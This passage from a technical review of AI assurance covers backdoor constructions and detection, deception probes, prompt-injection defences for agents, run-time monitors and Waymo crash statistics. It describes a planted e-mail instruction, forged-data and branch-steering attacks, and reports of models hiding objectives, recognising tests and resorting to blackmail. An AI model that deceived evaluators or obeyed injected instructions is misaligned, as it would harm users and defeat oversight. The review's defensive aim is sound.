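φ(x) = cos(2π(w·x + b)),

and training only adjusts how the model adds up the features. An honest developer draws each w from a normal distribution. A dishonest one picks a secret vector s and draws the weights so that w·s is always close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or −2.5. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, so φ(x + s) ≈ −φ(x). All the features change sign, and so does their weighted sum, which reverses the classifier's answer. To distinguish these weights from honest ones, an assessor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers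 believe to be intractable.

Both results therefore depend on unproven but widely accepted cryptographic assumptions. The second also applies only if the attacker controls the random numbers used in training, and it does not cover deep networks trained in the usual way. It still rules out a general-purpose scanner that could certify any model from any supplier as free of backdoors.

An attacker who can only poison data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of training examples, such as "this text contains the trigger". A training procedure that installs the trigger rule this way learns it from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the model can't learn it and the attack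 fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this.

Kaneko's theorem is of limited help to an assessor because it assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. An assessor might get these from investigating an attack, but rarely from inspecting a model before release. The theorem does mean that an assessor needs to know who controlled the training. A dishonest supplier can use the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, but outsiders who slipped documents into a web collection cannot.

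### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. In theory this is easy for some tasks. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function g, so that g(x + r) = g(x) + g(r), and that the arithmetic wraps round like the hours on a clock. Instead of asking the model f about x directly, the user picks a random r and computes

f(x + r) − f(r).

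Both x + r and r are now completely random inputs, so a trigger in x has no effect. If the model is wrong on 0.1% of all inputs, the result is wrong at most 0.2% of the time, even if an attacker chose x. The user doesn't need to know what the trigger is. But the method relies on an exact relation between answers to different inputs, and nobody knows of one for road signs or English sentences.

Practical methods retrain the model instead. One from the TrojAI programme, Selective Amnesia, first trains the model on clean examples with random labels until it has forgotten both its task and the backdoor. It then restores the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Reese and colleagues score such methods by how much of the backdoor they remove and how much ability they preserve:

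(A_before − A_after)/A_before × C_after/C_before,

where A is the attack's success rate and C is the score on ordinary tests. A perfect method scores 1. The best entry listed for language models scored 0.52, and Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* gives a more optimistic assessment of adversarial training that alters activations instead of inputs, which improved backdoor removal in the models tested. It also acknowledges that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. An assessor can count retraining as a precaution, but cannot measure what remains of a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

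### What records of origin can establish

Records are often more reliable than scanners for establishing where a model came from. Three kinds are useful:

- A data provenance record lists where each part of the training data came from, when the developer collected it and how the developer changed it.
- A model signature lets a customer confirm that the model file is the one its publisher signed. The publisher calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the file and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the check fails.
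- A bill of materials lists the parts of a product, including the original model, the datasets and the software libraries.

Reese and colleagues warn of typosquatting, in which an attacker publishes data under a name easily mistaken for a trusted one. Buyers who check signatures against the right publisher's key will notice the substitution. A bill of materials also shows which products are affected if someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned.

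None of the records describes how a model behaves. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, a perfect provenance record would have listed all 250 poisoned documents with their correct sources. A backdoored model can also have a valid signature, because its publisher may be the attacker or may not know about the backdoor. A certificate therefore needs a fingerprint for its "model version" row and other evidence for its "property" row.

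Records of the training run could do more. Goldwasser and colleagues' attack on random weights fails if the random numbers come from a public source that the developer cannot influence. An assessor would then have to confirm that the developer used those numbers, for instance by repeating the training. Repeating it is feasible for a small classifier but very expensive for a large language model, and the rounding differences described earlier can prevent an exact match.

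### Why good behaviour does not prove absence

An assessor may want to prove, for example, that a model has no backdoors or hidden objectives (aims it pursues without revealing them). Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot establish such claims. A model that hides an objective during tests produces the same test record as a model without one.

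This argument is strongest when the model can recognise a test. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail when their goals were in conflict, and in which models distinguished tests from real use. A model might recognise a test by clues such as invented company names or an implausibly convenient temptation.

Even imperfect recognition of tests makes clean results much less informative. In the first section's example, a safe system was about 20 times likelier to produce 300 clean trials than a dangerous system that fails once in 100 trials. If the dangerous system also recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in those, it fails once in 10,000 tests, and the safe system is only 1.03 times likelier to produce 300 clean trials. If it recognises every test, no number of clean trials can distinguish the two systems. More realistic tests reduce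 the problem, but the assessor usually doesn't know how often the system recognises them.

Seth and Sankarapu compared this limit with what governments ask for. They reviewed 21 governance instruments: 17 laws, guidelines and similar documents from 13 jurisdictions, plus four for comparison, including a vetoed Californian bill and AI companies' voluntary frameworks. For each instrument, they estimated how much access to a model the instrument's claims assume and how much independent testers usually get.

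They discuss seven in detail. They rated only Singapore's testing framework as partly verifiable with the access testers have today. They judged that better access arrangements could close the gap for the EU AI Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 got the worst rating, because checking its claims about catastrophic risk would require access that no independent tester routinely has.

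The review is better evidence about testers' access than about what the laws require. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also acknowledge that a company may satisfy a law with documents alone, even if nobody can verify the underlying claim.

Aviation regulators accept test evidence and structured safety arguments without proof that a fault is absent. Seth and Sankarapu argue that this precedent does not apply to advanced AI, because physics limits how an aircraft can fail and no comparable limits are known for advanced AI. They do accept behavioural tests for bounded claims, such as error rates across groups or resistance to specified changes. Limiting behavioural tests to such claims seems right, and these claims include much of what buyers want certified.

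### Probes that read a model's activations

If behaviour can't settle the question, activations might. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for one direction in them. In one common version, the researcher collects the activations h for many honest and many deceptive answers and subtracts the averages:

w = mean of h for deceptive answers − mean of h for honest answers.

A new answer's score is w·h, and the answer counts as deceptive if its score is above a threshold. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes separated honest from strategically deceptive answers with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. They caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The probes did far better than most backdoor scanners, but at that rate a service that gives a million honest answers a day would still get 10,000 false alarms daily.

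A probe may respond to something more superficial than deception. The TrojAI evaluators trained probes to detect when a backdoor was active in 40 language models, and the median best score was an AUC of 0.993. In one version of the test, probes did well even on the raw input, before the model had processed it, because they only had to detect the trigger. When the evaluators added the trigger's last word to the clean examples, probes on the raw input did no better than chance. Performance recovered for probes a few layers into the model, which suggests that those probes were detecting a sign of the backdoor itself.

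Assessors can't reuse one model's probe on another, because the same direction means something different in the second model. They therefore need new labelled examples for every model, and probably after every retraining. They can get examples of deception by instructing the model to lie or by building a situation that rewards lying. They can't get examples of a hidden objective that nobody has found, so they have to hope that it resembles the deception used to build the probe.

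Some evidence suggests that probes carry over to new behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes detected when backdoored models were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, even when researchers built the probes from general pairs of statements that didn't contain the trigger. But researchers had planted these backdoors. The probes also respond only once the trigger is present, so they suit monitoring a system in use better than inspecting it beforehand.

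### Auditing games and sparse autoencoders

In a blind auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. This tests the whole investigation, including the auditors' judgement about where to look. In the game that Seth and Sankarapu describe, the teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data. This result supports giving auditors more than the ability to chat with the model, but it doesn't show how much the tools alone helped, because access to the data may have helped as much.

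The result may not carry over to objectives that arise by accident, because an objective that a team plants on purpose may leave clearer traces in the data and weights than one that emerges during ordinary training. To estimate a false-alarm rate, organisers would also need to include models with no hidden objective and count how often auditors report one.

Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would find concepts without labelled examples. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of features, often many thousands, and represents each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and name it, for example "quantity" or "music". The list might include a feature for a hidden objective even if nobody knew to look for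 it.

Sparse autoencoders have had disappointing results on practical tasks. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which the autoencoders did worse than linear probes, and one in which they did no better than random baselines. The TrojAI evaluators trained sparse autoencoders, with 16,384 features for each of 12 layers, on a question-answering model with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". The trigger changed which features were active, but so did the harmless word "talkative", so the evaluators could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor.

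Methods that inspect a model's internals can do better when the researcher knows the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features almost perfectly separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts in one- and eight-billion-parameter language models. The features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the resulting behaviour, but switching off certain other features suppressed it. However, an assessor who already knows the trigger has little need for the method, and its results are weak without that knowledge.

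### Adding internal evidence to a certificate

Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which developers support a claim with three kinds of internal evidence. For the claim that a model refuses to give detailed instructions for biological weapons, the developer would supply:

1. a linear probe that recognises such requests, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on examples the developer has not seen;
2. an experiment that disables parts of the network and shows which ones the refusals depend on;
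3. a comparison showing that the relevant internal pattern appeared during safety training.

An independent tester would repeat all three inside protected hardware and publish the result even if the evidence failed. Seth and Sankarapu think the probes and smaller versions of the second experiment are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not feasible for models with more than 400 billion.

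A developer could train a model to produce the expected internal patterns without the behaviour they are supposed to indicate. Faking three kinds of evidence is harder than faking one, but nobody has measured how much harder. The trial is also limited to claims that a tester can check on examples, such as that the model refuses a listed type of request, which excludes the claim that the model has no hidden objective.

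An assessor can still sign a narrower statement about absence. For a backdoor, the assessor would state that a named scanner found nothing, and list the kinds of trigger the scanner can find and its detection and false-alarm rates on models of the same design. For most current language models, nobody has yet measured those rates on enough models to report them.

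## Limiting damage through the design of the surrounding system

No method described so far can show that a language model will always resist manipulation, but engineers can restrict what a manipulated model can do. They then need to show that an injected instruction cannot make the system, for example, send a file to a stranger, even if the model obeys it. They can sometimes prove this because ordinary software, such as the program that carries out the model's tool calls, controls whether the file is sent.

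Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend limiting damage through system design. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both agents and their defences rely on current language models. They therefore propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

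### An e-mail assistant and a planted instruction

Suppose Alice asks an assistant to summarise today's e-mail. The assistant can read her mail, open her files and send messages. One e-mail, from an attacker, contains an instruction to forward a contract from her files to an outside address. In a simple agent, the surrounding program carries out every call the model produces, so if the model follows the instruction, the program sends the contract.

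The simplest remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Summarising Alice's mail requires only permission to read it. Without a sending tool, the model can still write a forwarding command, but the command has no effect. The screen that shows the summary must not leak data either. If it loads images from the web, a manipulated summary could include an image address that contains private data, and the attacker's server would receive that data.

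An assistant with many duties needs the sending tool at other times, so the program can withdraw it only when the assistant reads untrusted material. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows that the program must withdraw the tool before the model sees any untrusted text. If the assistant reads an untrusted e-mail and then a private file, and loses the tool only after that, the model can send the file before the tool is withdrawn. Withdrawing the tool after the e-mail but before the file still exposes anything private the assistant remembers from earlier sessions.

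### What a proof about an agent covers

Dongol compares the deployed agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys outside text. Take two runs with the same attacker input and different secrets, s₁ and s₂. The agent leaks the pair (s₁, s₂) if the attacker observes something different in the two runs. The deployed agent is "relatively secure" if

every pair that the deployed agent leaks is also a pair that the reference agent leaks for some attacker input.

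This definition permits intended disclosures. If Alice wants her calendar sent to anyone who requests a meeting, the reference agent sends it too, so an attacker who obtains the calendar through an injection gains nothing new.

According to the main theorem, an agent is relatively secure if its first read of untrusted content permanently removes every tool an injection could use. This holds whatever the plan and whatever the attacker writes. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. A proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, has checked the proof.

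The theorem covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out an injection that deletes Alice's files. It also requires every tool call and every untrusted read to pass through the monitor, so it doesn't apply to an agent with an unmonitored browser. Even for leaks, the definition of security can be too weak. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone who guesses Alice's door code whether the guess is right. For any two possible codes, some guess would reveal which one is hers, so the definition treats the reference agent as already leaking the difference between them. An agent that sends out the whole code because of an injection therefore still counts as secure. Dongol points this out and defines a stricter version. An assessor would have to state which version the proof uses.

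### Separating instructions from data

Now suppose Alice wants the summary sent to her manager. The assistant has to send a message after reading the attacker's e-mail, so withdrawing the tool would break the task. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, handles this case with two language models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. A planning model sees Alice's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the e-mail. It writes a short program:

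```
mail = read_email(day="today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these messages", mail)
send_email(to="manager", body=summary)
```

The quarantined model reads the messages but has no tools, so it can only return text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps the mail and the summary in variables that the planning model can't read. The attacker's instruction reaches only the quarantined model. No line of the program opens or forwards the contract, so the interpreter never does.

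The design fixes the sequence of actions but not the content passed between them. The attacker may still get the quarantined model to write a false or empty summary, which the manager then receives in Alice's name. If the program had taken the manager's address from one of the e-mails, the attacker could have changed the recipient as well.

### Tracking where data may go

Labels on data can prevent the change of recipient. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that labels each piece of data with the people who may read it and the people who could have written it. When the system combines two pieces x and y, it computes:

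readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),
writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y).

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one e-mail and Alice, Carol and Dan may read another, a summary of both may go only to Alice and Carol. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks two rules:

- A consequential action may go ahead only if the decision to take it, and the data it uses, come from trusted sources.
- Information may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

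Both rules stop the attacker's request for the contract, because the request came from an untrusted e-mail and the outside address is not among the contract's readers. But the rule on trusted sources would also stop Alice's summary, because its text comes from untrusted e-mail. FIDES therefore allows a policy to require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message body. Alice's summary can then be sent, though it could still be false.

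Some tasks can't be planned in advance, such as "if anyone asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar". For these, the system can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no. An attacker can then influence only one bit of the plan, which is too little to carry an instruction, although the details of the meeting still come from the e-mail.

### Asking a person to approve

Developers often require human approval for risky actions, but how much this helps depends on exactly what the person approves. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, but her approval allows the next message, whatever it contains. An injected call can use that approval first to send private data. The monitor then blocks Alice's reply. Tying the approval to the exact text and recipient prevents this.

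Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Flow tracking reduces the load, because the system needs approval only for calls that fail a rule. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), it cut the number of approval requests by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, with the same share of tasks completed.

People who approve an agent's actions also need accurate information. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) misled coding assistants with forged records. The assistants asked for confirmation, but the reasoning they displayed was based on the forged records and made a malicious change look safe. An approval screen should therefore show information taken directly from the tools instead of the model's description of it.

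### Results on AgentDojo and later benchmarks

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, so testers can measure how much useful work a defence prevents as well as how often attacks succeed. Permission systems such as Progent check each tool call against a list of rules. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives Progent's results along with CaMeL's original ones. *Kairos* (2026) also enforces security at the boundary between the agent and its tools. *SPA* (2026) adds flow tracking to an agent that plans first, and *SecureClaw* (2026) includes a re-run of CaMeL. In the table, results without the defence appear before the arrow, and results with it appear after.

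| Design | Reported by | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | *Where Agent Defenses Fail* | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Kairos | *Kairos* | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | 152 attacks → 0 | 82% → 52% |
| Flow tracking added to a fixed plan | *SPA* | 0.4% → 0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
| CaMeL, original test | *Where Agent Defenses Fail* | not stated | 84% → 77% |
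| CaMeL, re-run | *SecureClaw* | 0% with defence | 29.9% with defence |

The FIDES task figures are averages over the 97 tasks, and its attack counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged the benchmark had scored wrongly. Small gaps between rows are not meaningful because the models and test set-ups differ. Strict flow tracking still has a clear drawback, since with it switched on in *SPA*, about 53% of trials stopped before execution, typically because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data.

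Part of this loss is unavoidable. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a defence against injected instructions has to prevent. Better models can recover some of the rest. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without flow rules lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest.

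CaMeL's results vary so much that a buyer shouldn't rely on any published figure. Its planning model has to write the code that handles a tool's output before seeing that output, so testers must first document the format of every output. Differences in this preparation may explain part of the gap between the 77% and 29.9% results.

Resisting AgentDojo's fixed attacks is now weak evidence of security. In a version for several cooperating agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any added defence. The later benchmark *AgentDyn* (2026) has more realistic tasks, but it reports that its attacks are also weak against the newest models. Kairos let 1.7% of these attacks succeed while completing 51.7% of ordinary tasks. According to *guardscope* (2026), only one published study has tried adaptive attacks on a policy-based monitor. It used a single attack template against Progent, which withstood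 it.

Assurance for CaMeL and FIDES has to come mainly from the argument about their design, with tests to catch mistakes in the code. The argument for Progent is less complete because, as *AutoDojo* notes, another language model derives Progent's rules from the user's task. The checker will enforce a rule even if it is badly written.

### Attacks that remain

False data can do harm even when the agent follows the right plan. Choi and colleagues forged details such as the sender of a message, so that the agent carried out its user's task with the attacker's data. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an agent using GPT-5.2 with no added defence, compared with 0.2% for AgentDojo's injected instructions. Progent reduced their success rate to 22.2%, and CaMeL without flow rules reduced it to 25.0%.

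Adding CaMeL's normal flow rules lowered the attack success rate only to 23.1%, because a programming error dropped the "untrusted" label when the quarantined model extracted a value. This error shows that an assessor has to examine the code that enforces the rules as well as the design. CaMeL's strict mode stopped all 108 attacks but cut ordinary task completion from 86.5% to 36.5%.

An attacker can also choose among actions that the plan already allows. Suppose a program pays again if the page shows that the payment failed. Anyone who controls the page can then cause a second payment without adding an instruction. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a fake button can be enough to steer the agent.

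Protection can fail when agents work together, even if each is secure by itself. Peters-Gill et al. asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted, including an attacker's instruction from the database, so it also e-mailed the data to an outsider. Passing instructions and data through separate channels fixed this. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels.

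Labels can also miss indirect influence. Suppose a program sets a flag to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an e-mail contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the flag still depends on the e-mail, but CaMeL's interpreter may still treat the flag as trusted. A certificate for such an agent should therefore specify the harmful actions that the design rules out, the data that count as trusted and the version of the enforcing software.

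### A simple controller that takes over

In physical systems, engineers use run-time assurance for the same purpose. A monitor watches a learned controller and switches to a simpler backup when the system gets close to a safety limit. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. According to *GURU* (2026), engineers have since used it in flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it as a practical complement to design-time checks.

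The method works only if the backup can still reach a safe state when it takes over. Consider a warehouse robot whose backup controller simply brakes. At speed v and braking rate b, it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. It may also travel v·τ before the brakes act, where τ covers the time between two checks and the delay in the brakes. The monitor must therefore switch while the distance d to the nearest obstacle satisfies

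d > v·τ + v²/(2b).

For a robot limited to 2 metres per second, with b = 1 metre per second squared and τ = 0.2 seconds, the right-hand side is 2.4 metres. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, it rises to 4.4 metres. On that floor, a robot whose sensor has a range of only 3 metres would have to stay below about 1.6 metres per second. The guarantee therefore depends on the sensor's range and on a realistic estimate of the worst floor. An e-mail can't be stopped once it is sent, so the agent designs above check each call before it takes effect.

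*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two views of what needs proof. Some engineers thoroughly verify the monitor, the switch and the backup controller beforehand, so that the learned controller needs no proof. Others leave the backup controller unverified too, and check its planned path while the system runs. If no new path passes the check, the system follows the last path that passed.

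Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used run-time checks of this kind in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. They proved the architecture safe and tested it on neural networks that steer groups of simulated F-16 aircraft. The networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions. The checks remove the need for the proofs about neural controllers discussed earlier, which so far work only for small networks, but they still require a mathematical model of how the aircraft move.

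The monitor also needs data on where the obstacles are. If that data comes from the same camera network that the learned controller uses, one altered image can cause errors in both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that copies of a learned component tend to share its faults, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces this problem. A car's monitor could use radar to measure the distance to a wall. But radar can't read a stop sign, so run-time assurance protects against collisions with visible obstacles much better than against a missed sign.

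### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor, called an out-of-distribution detector, detects inputs unlike the training data, such as a type of road sign that the classifier has never seen. A simple detector raises an alarm when the classifier's probability for its most probable class is below a threshold. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for such detectors, distinguishes near cases, which differ from the training data in content but are similar in style, from far cases, which differ in both.

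Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that it wrongly accepts. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses this measure among others. The detector then rejects the other 5% of familiar inputs, which for a camera that takes 30 images a second means 5,400 false alarms an hour. Reducing them to one an hour would mean rejecting only one familiar image in 108,000, and the more lenient threshold would let more unfamiliar images through.

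The share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted also depends on which ones the testers choose. A rate measured on pictures of fabric and bark doesn't apply to foreign road signs.

A useful detector must also tolerate ordinary variation. It should accept a known sign in the rain and reject an unknown sign in sunshine, even though the rain may change the pixels more than the unknown sign does. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) tested this by requiring detectors to accept blurred, restyled and newly collected photographs of known classes, and found it a significant challenge for every method it examined.

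A learned detector, or one that relies on the classifier's probabilities, can fail on the same inputs as the classifier. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 1% of images and the detector misses 5% of those errors on average. If this rate holds in use, 0.05% of images cause an undetected error. If a new camera produces images that both programs handle poorly, the detector may miss nearly all the errors, and the rate of undetected errors approaches 1%. An attacker can also search for such images, as the attacks on detectors described earlier showed. An assessor therefore has to measure how often the two fail together under the conditions in which the product will be used, rather than multiply their separate error rates.

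## Records from deployed systems

A test only approximates the conditions in which customers use a product, whereas an operating record comes from those conditions. Nobody could sample the traffic-sign certificate's distribution D in advance, but a fleet that has driven for a year has sampled it, including the dirty lenses and odd junctions that test designers didn't think of. The record still covers only past events that someone noticed and reported.

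Automated driving has the fullest record. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report automated-vehicle crashes under its Standing General Order. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, also publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate.

### How many miles it takes to count deaths

The research organisation RAND used US figures for 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, the 3/n rule requires

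3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. In a post to a mailing list on system safety, Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes RAND's illustration that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same calculation for injuries gives only about 4 million miles.

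A fleet whose true fatality rate is half that of human drivers has only a 22% chance of passing this test, which requires covering 275 million miles without a death. After one death, the requirement rises to about 430 million miles.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, but Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It is also uncertain which human rate to compare against. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports the company's finding that drivers on surface streets (roads other than freeways) in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston. The national average is about three times the Boston rate, so a fleet in Boston would need roughly three times as many miles to show that it matches local drivers as to show that it matches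 the national average.

### Comparisons with human drivers

The evidence is strong for less severe crashes. Waymo itself conducted the latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter* (by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), which matched human crash rates to the places and hours in which its cars drove.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide a more independent check in *Rise of the machines*, which is so far only a preprint. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. Companies have to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, so they read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They started with 1,692 records and had 736 crashes left after removing duplicates and applying exclusions. They considered 159 of these reportable or possibly reportable,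 and 64 of the 159 involved a driverless Waymo.

A third comparison uses liability claims instead of crash reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked on it with Waymo, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | Waymo miles | Human comparison group | Waymo's rate relative to that group |
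|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Drivers in the same places at the same times | Injury crashes 82% lower (77–88%), airbag crashes 86% lower (80–93%), serious or fatal injury crashes 90% lower (78–100%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | All drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways | Police-reportable crashes 68% lower (60–75%) |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Drivers of recent car models | Property-damage claims 86% lower, bodily-injury claims 90% lower |

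All three studies depend on Waymo for the mileage. An error in those figures is unlikely to explain such large differences, but an assessor would want to check them against the company's own logs. Other companies publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. This method covers every company that files reports but does not give crash rates.

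The advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. The first three columns of figures below are from Waymo's safety page. They cover 271.3 million miles and count crashes with any injury. The last column is from Teoh and colleagues and counts all police-reportable crashes, so the categories match only roughly.

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference | Ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate, IIHS study |
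|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% | 0.30 (0.19–0.47) |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), also found the largest reduction at intersections, where Waymo's injury crash rate was 96% (87–99%) below the human benchmark over 56.7 million miles. It found no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse.

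The IIHS ratio for cyclists rests on three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many, so the apparent contradiction in the cyclist row may not be real. Companies also have to report very minor contact with cyclists, which people seldom report to the police. In rear-end crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but the interval for that figure just includes no difference.

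### Which drivers to compare with

These studies disagree mostly because they use different crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's safety page lists 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues list 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most and adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area without that adjustment. Waymo therefore calculates a 90% reduction in injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues calculate 76%, although the two calculations also cover different years and count Waymo's own crashes differently.

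Across all cities, Waymo's 82% reduction would be about 74% without its allowance for unreported crashes. Both figures show a reduction, but a certificate that includes a percentage still has to identify the benchmark used.

Adjusting the human benchmark for time of day makes Waymo's record look better, because human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to about six times the average and Waymo's fleet does a larger share of its driving at those hours than people do. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that people driving at the same places and times as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population. This adjustment is fair for estimating what would happen if Waymo's cars replaced the people now driving. But it sets a lenient standard for judging whether the car drives as well as a sober, attentive person, because part of the night-time risk comes from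 tired and drunk drivers.

Nobody has the mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. Waymo uses such a driver as a standard only in simulation. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used ride-hail drivers in San Francisco for comparison instead. It found that automated cars with a human supervisor crashed about as often as those drivers, and that the driverless cars of Waymo's former competitor Cruise crashed more often than Waymo's. The samples were small, at about a million driverless miles for Waymo and fewer for Cruise, but the difference between the two companies shows why one company's record can't support a certificate for another's cars.

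In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was in the Waymo car, so fewer people could be hurt. This probably explains only a small part of the reduction in injuries, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large.

### When the software or the reporting rules change

Waymo's totals pool every software release since its driverless service began. The company explains that splitting the miles by release would make the statistics less precise. It says it approves each new release through a separate safety assessment and uses the crash record to check afterwards that this process works.

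Suppose a release drives 20 million miles without a death before an update replaces it. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound on its fatality rate of 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Injury crashes are much more informative because they are more common. At the rates on Waymo's safety page, human drivers would have about 75 injury crashes in 20 million miles and Waymo about 13, so it would soon be clear if a release had lost most of that advantage. A single release's operating record can therefore support a claim about injury crashes, but hardly one about deaths. Miles driven before an update also provide no evidence about any rare, deadly fault the update introduces.

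The reporting rules also changed in June 2025, when NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, so simple counts from before and after that date are not comparable. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, and NHTSA to keep one clear record per crash. They think reading every crash description by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

### Documented attacks on AI products

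None of these figures measures resistance to attack. If a sticker caused a car to miss a stop sign, the crash would enter the record like any other unless an investigator found the sticker. A low crash rate may also mean only that few people have tried to attack the cars.

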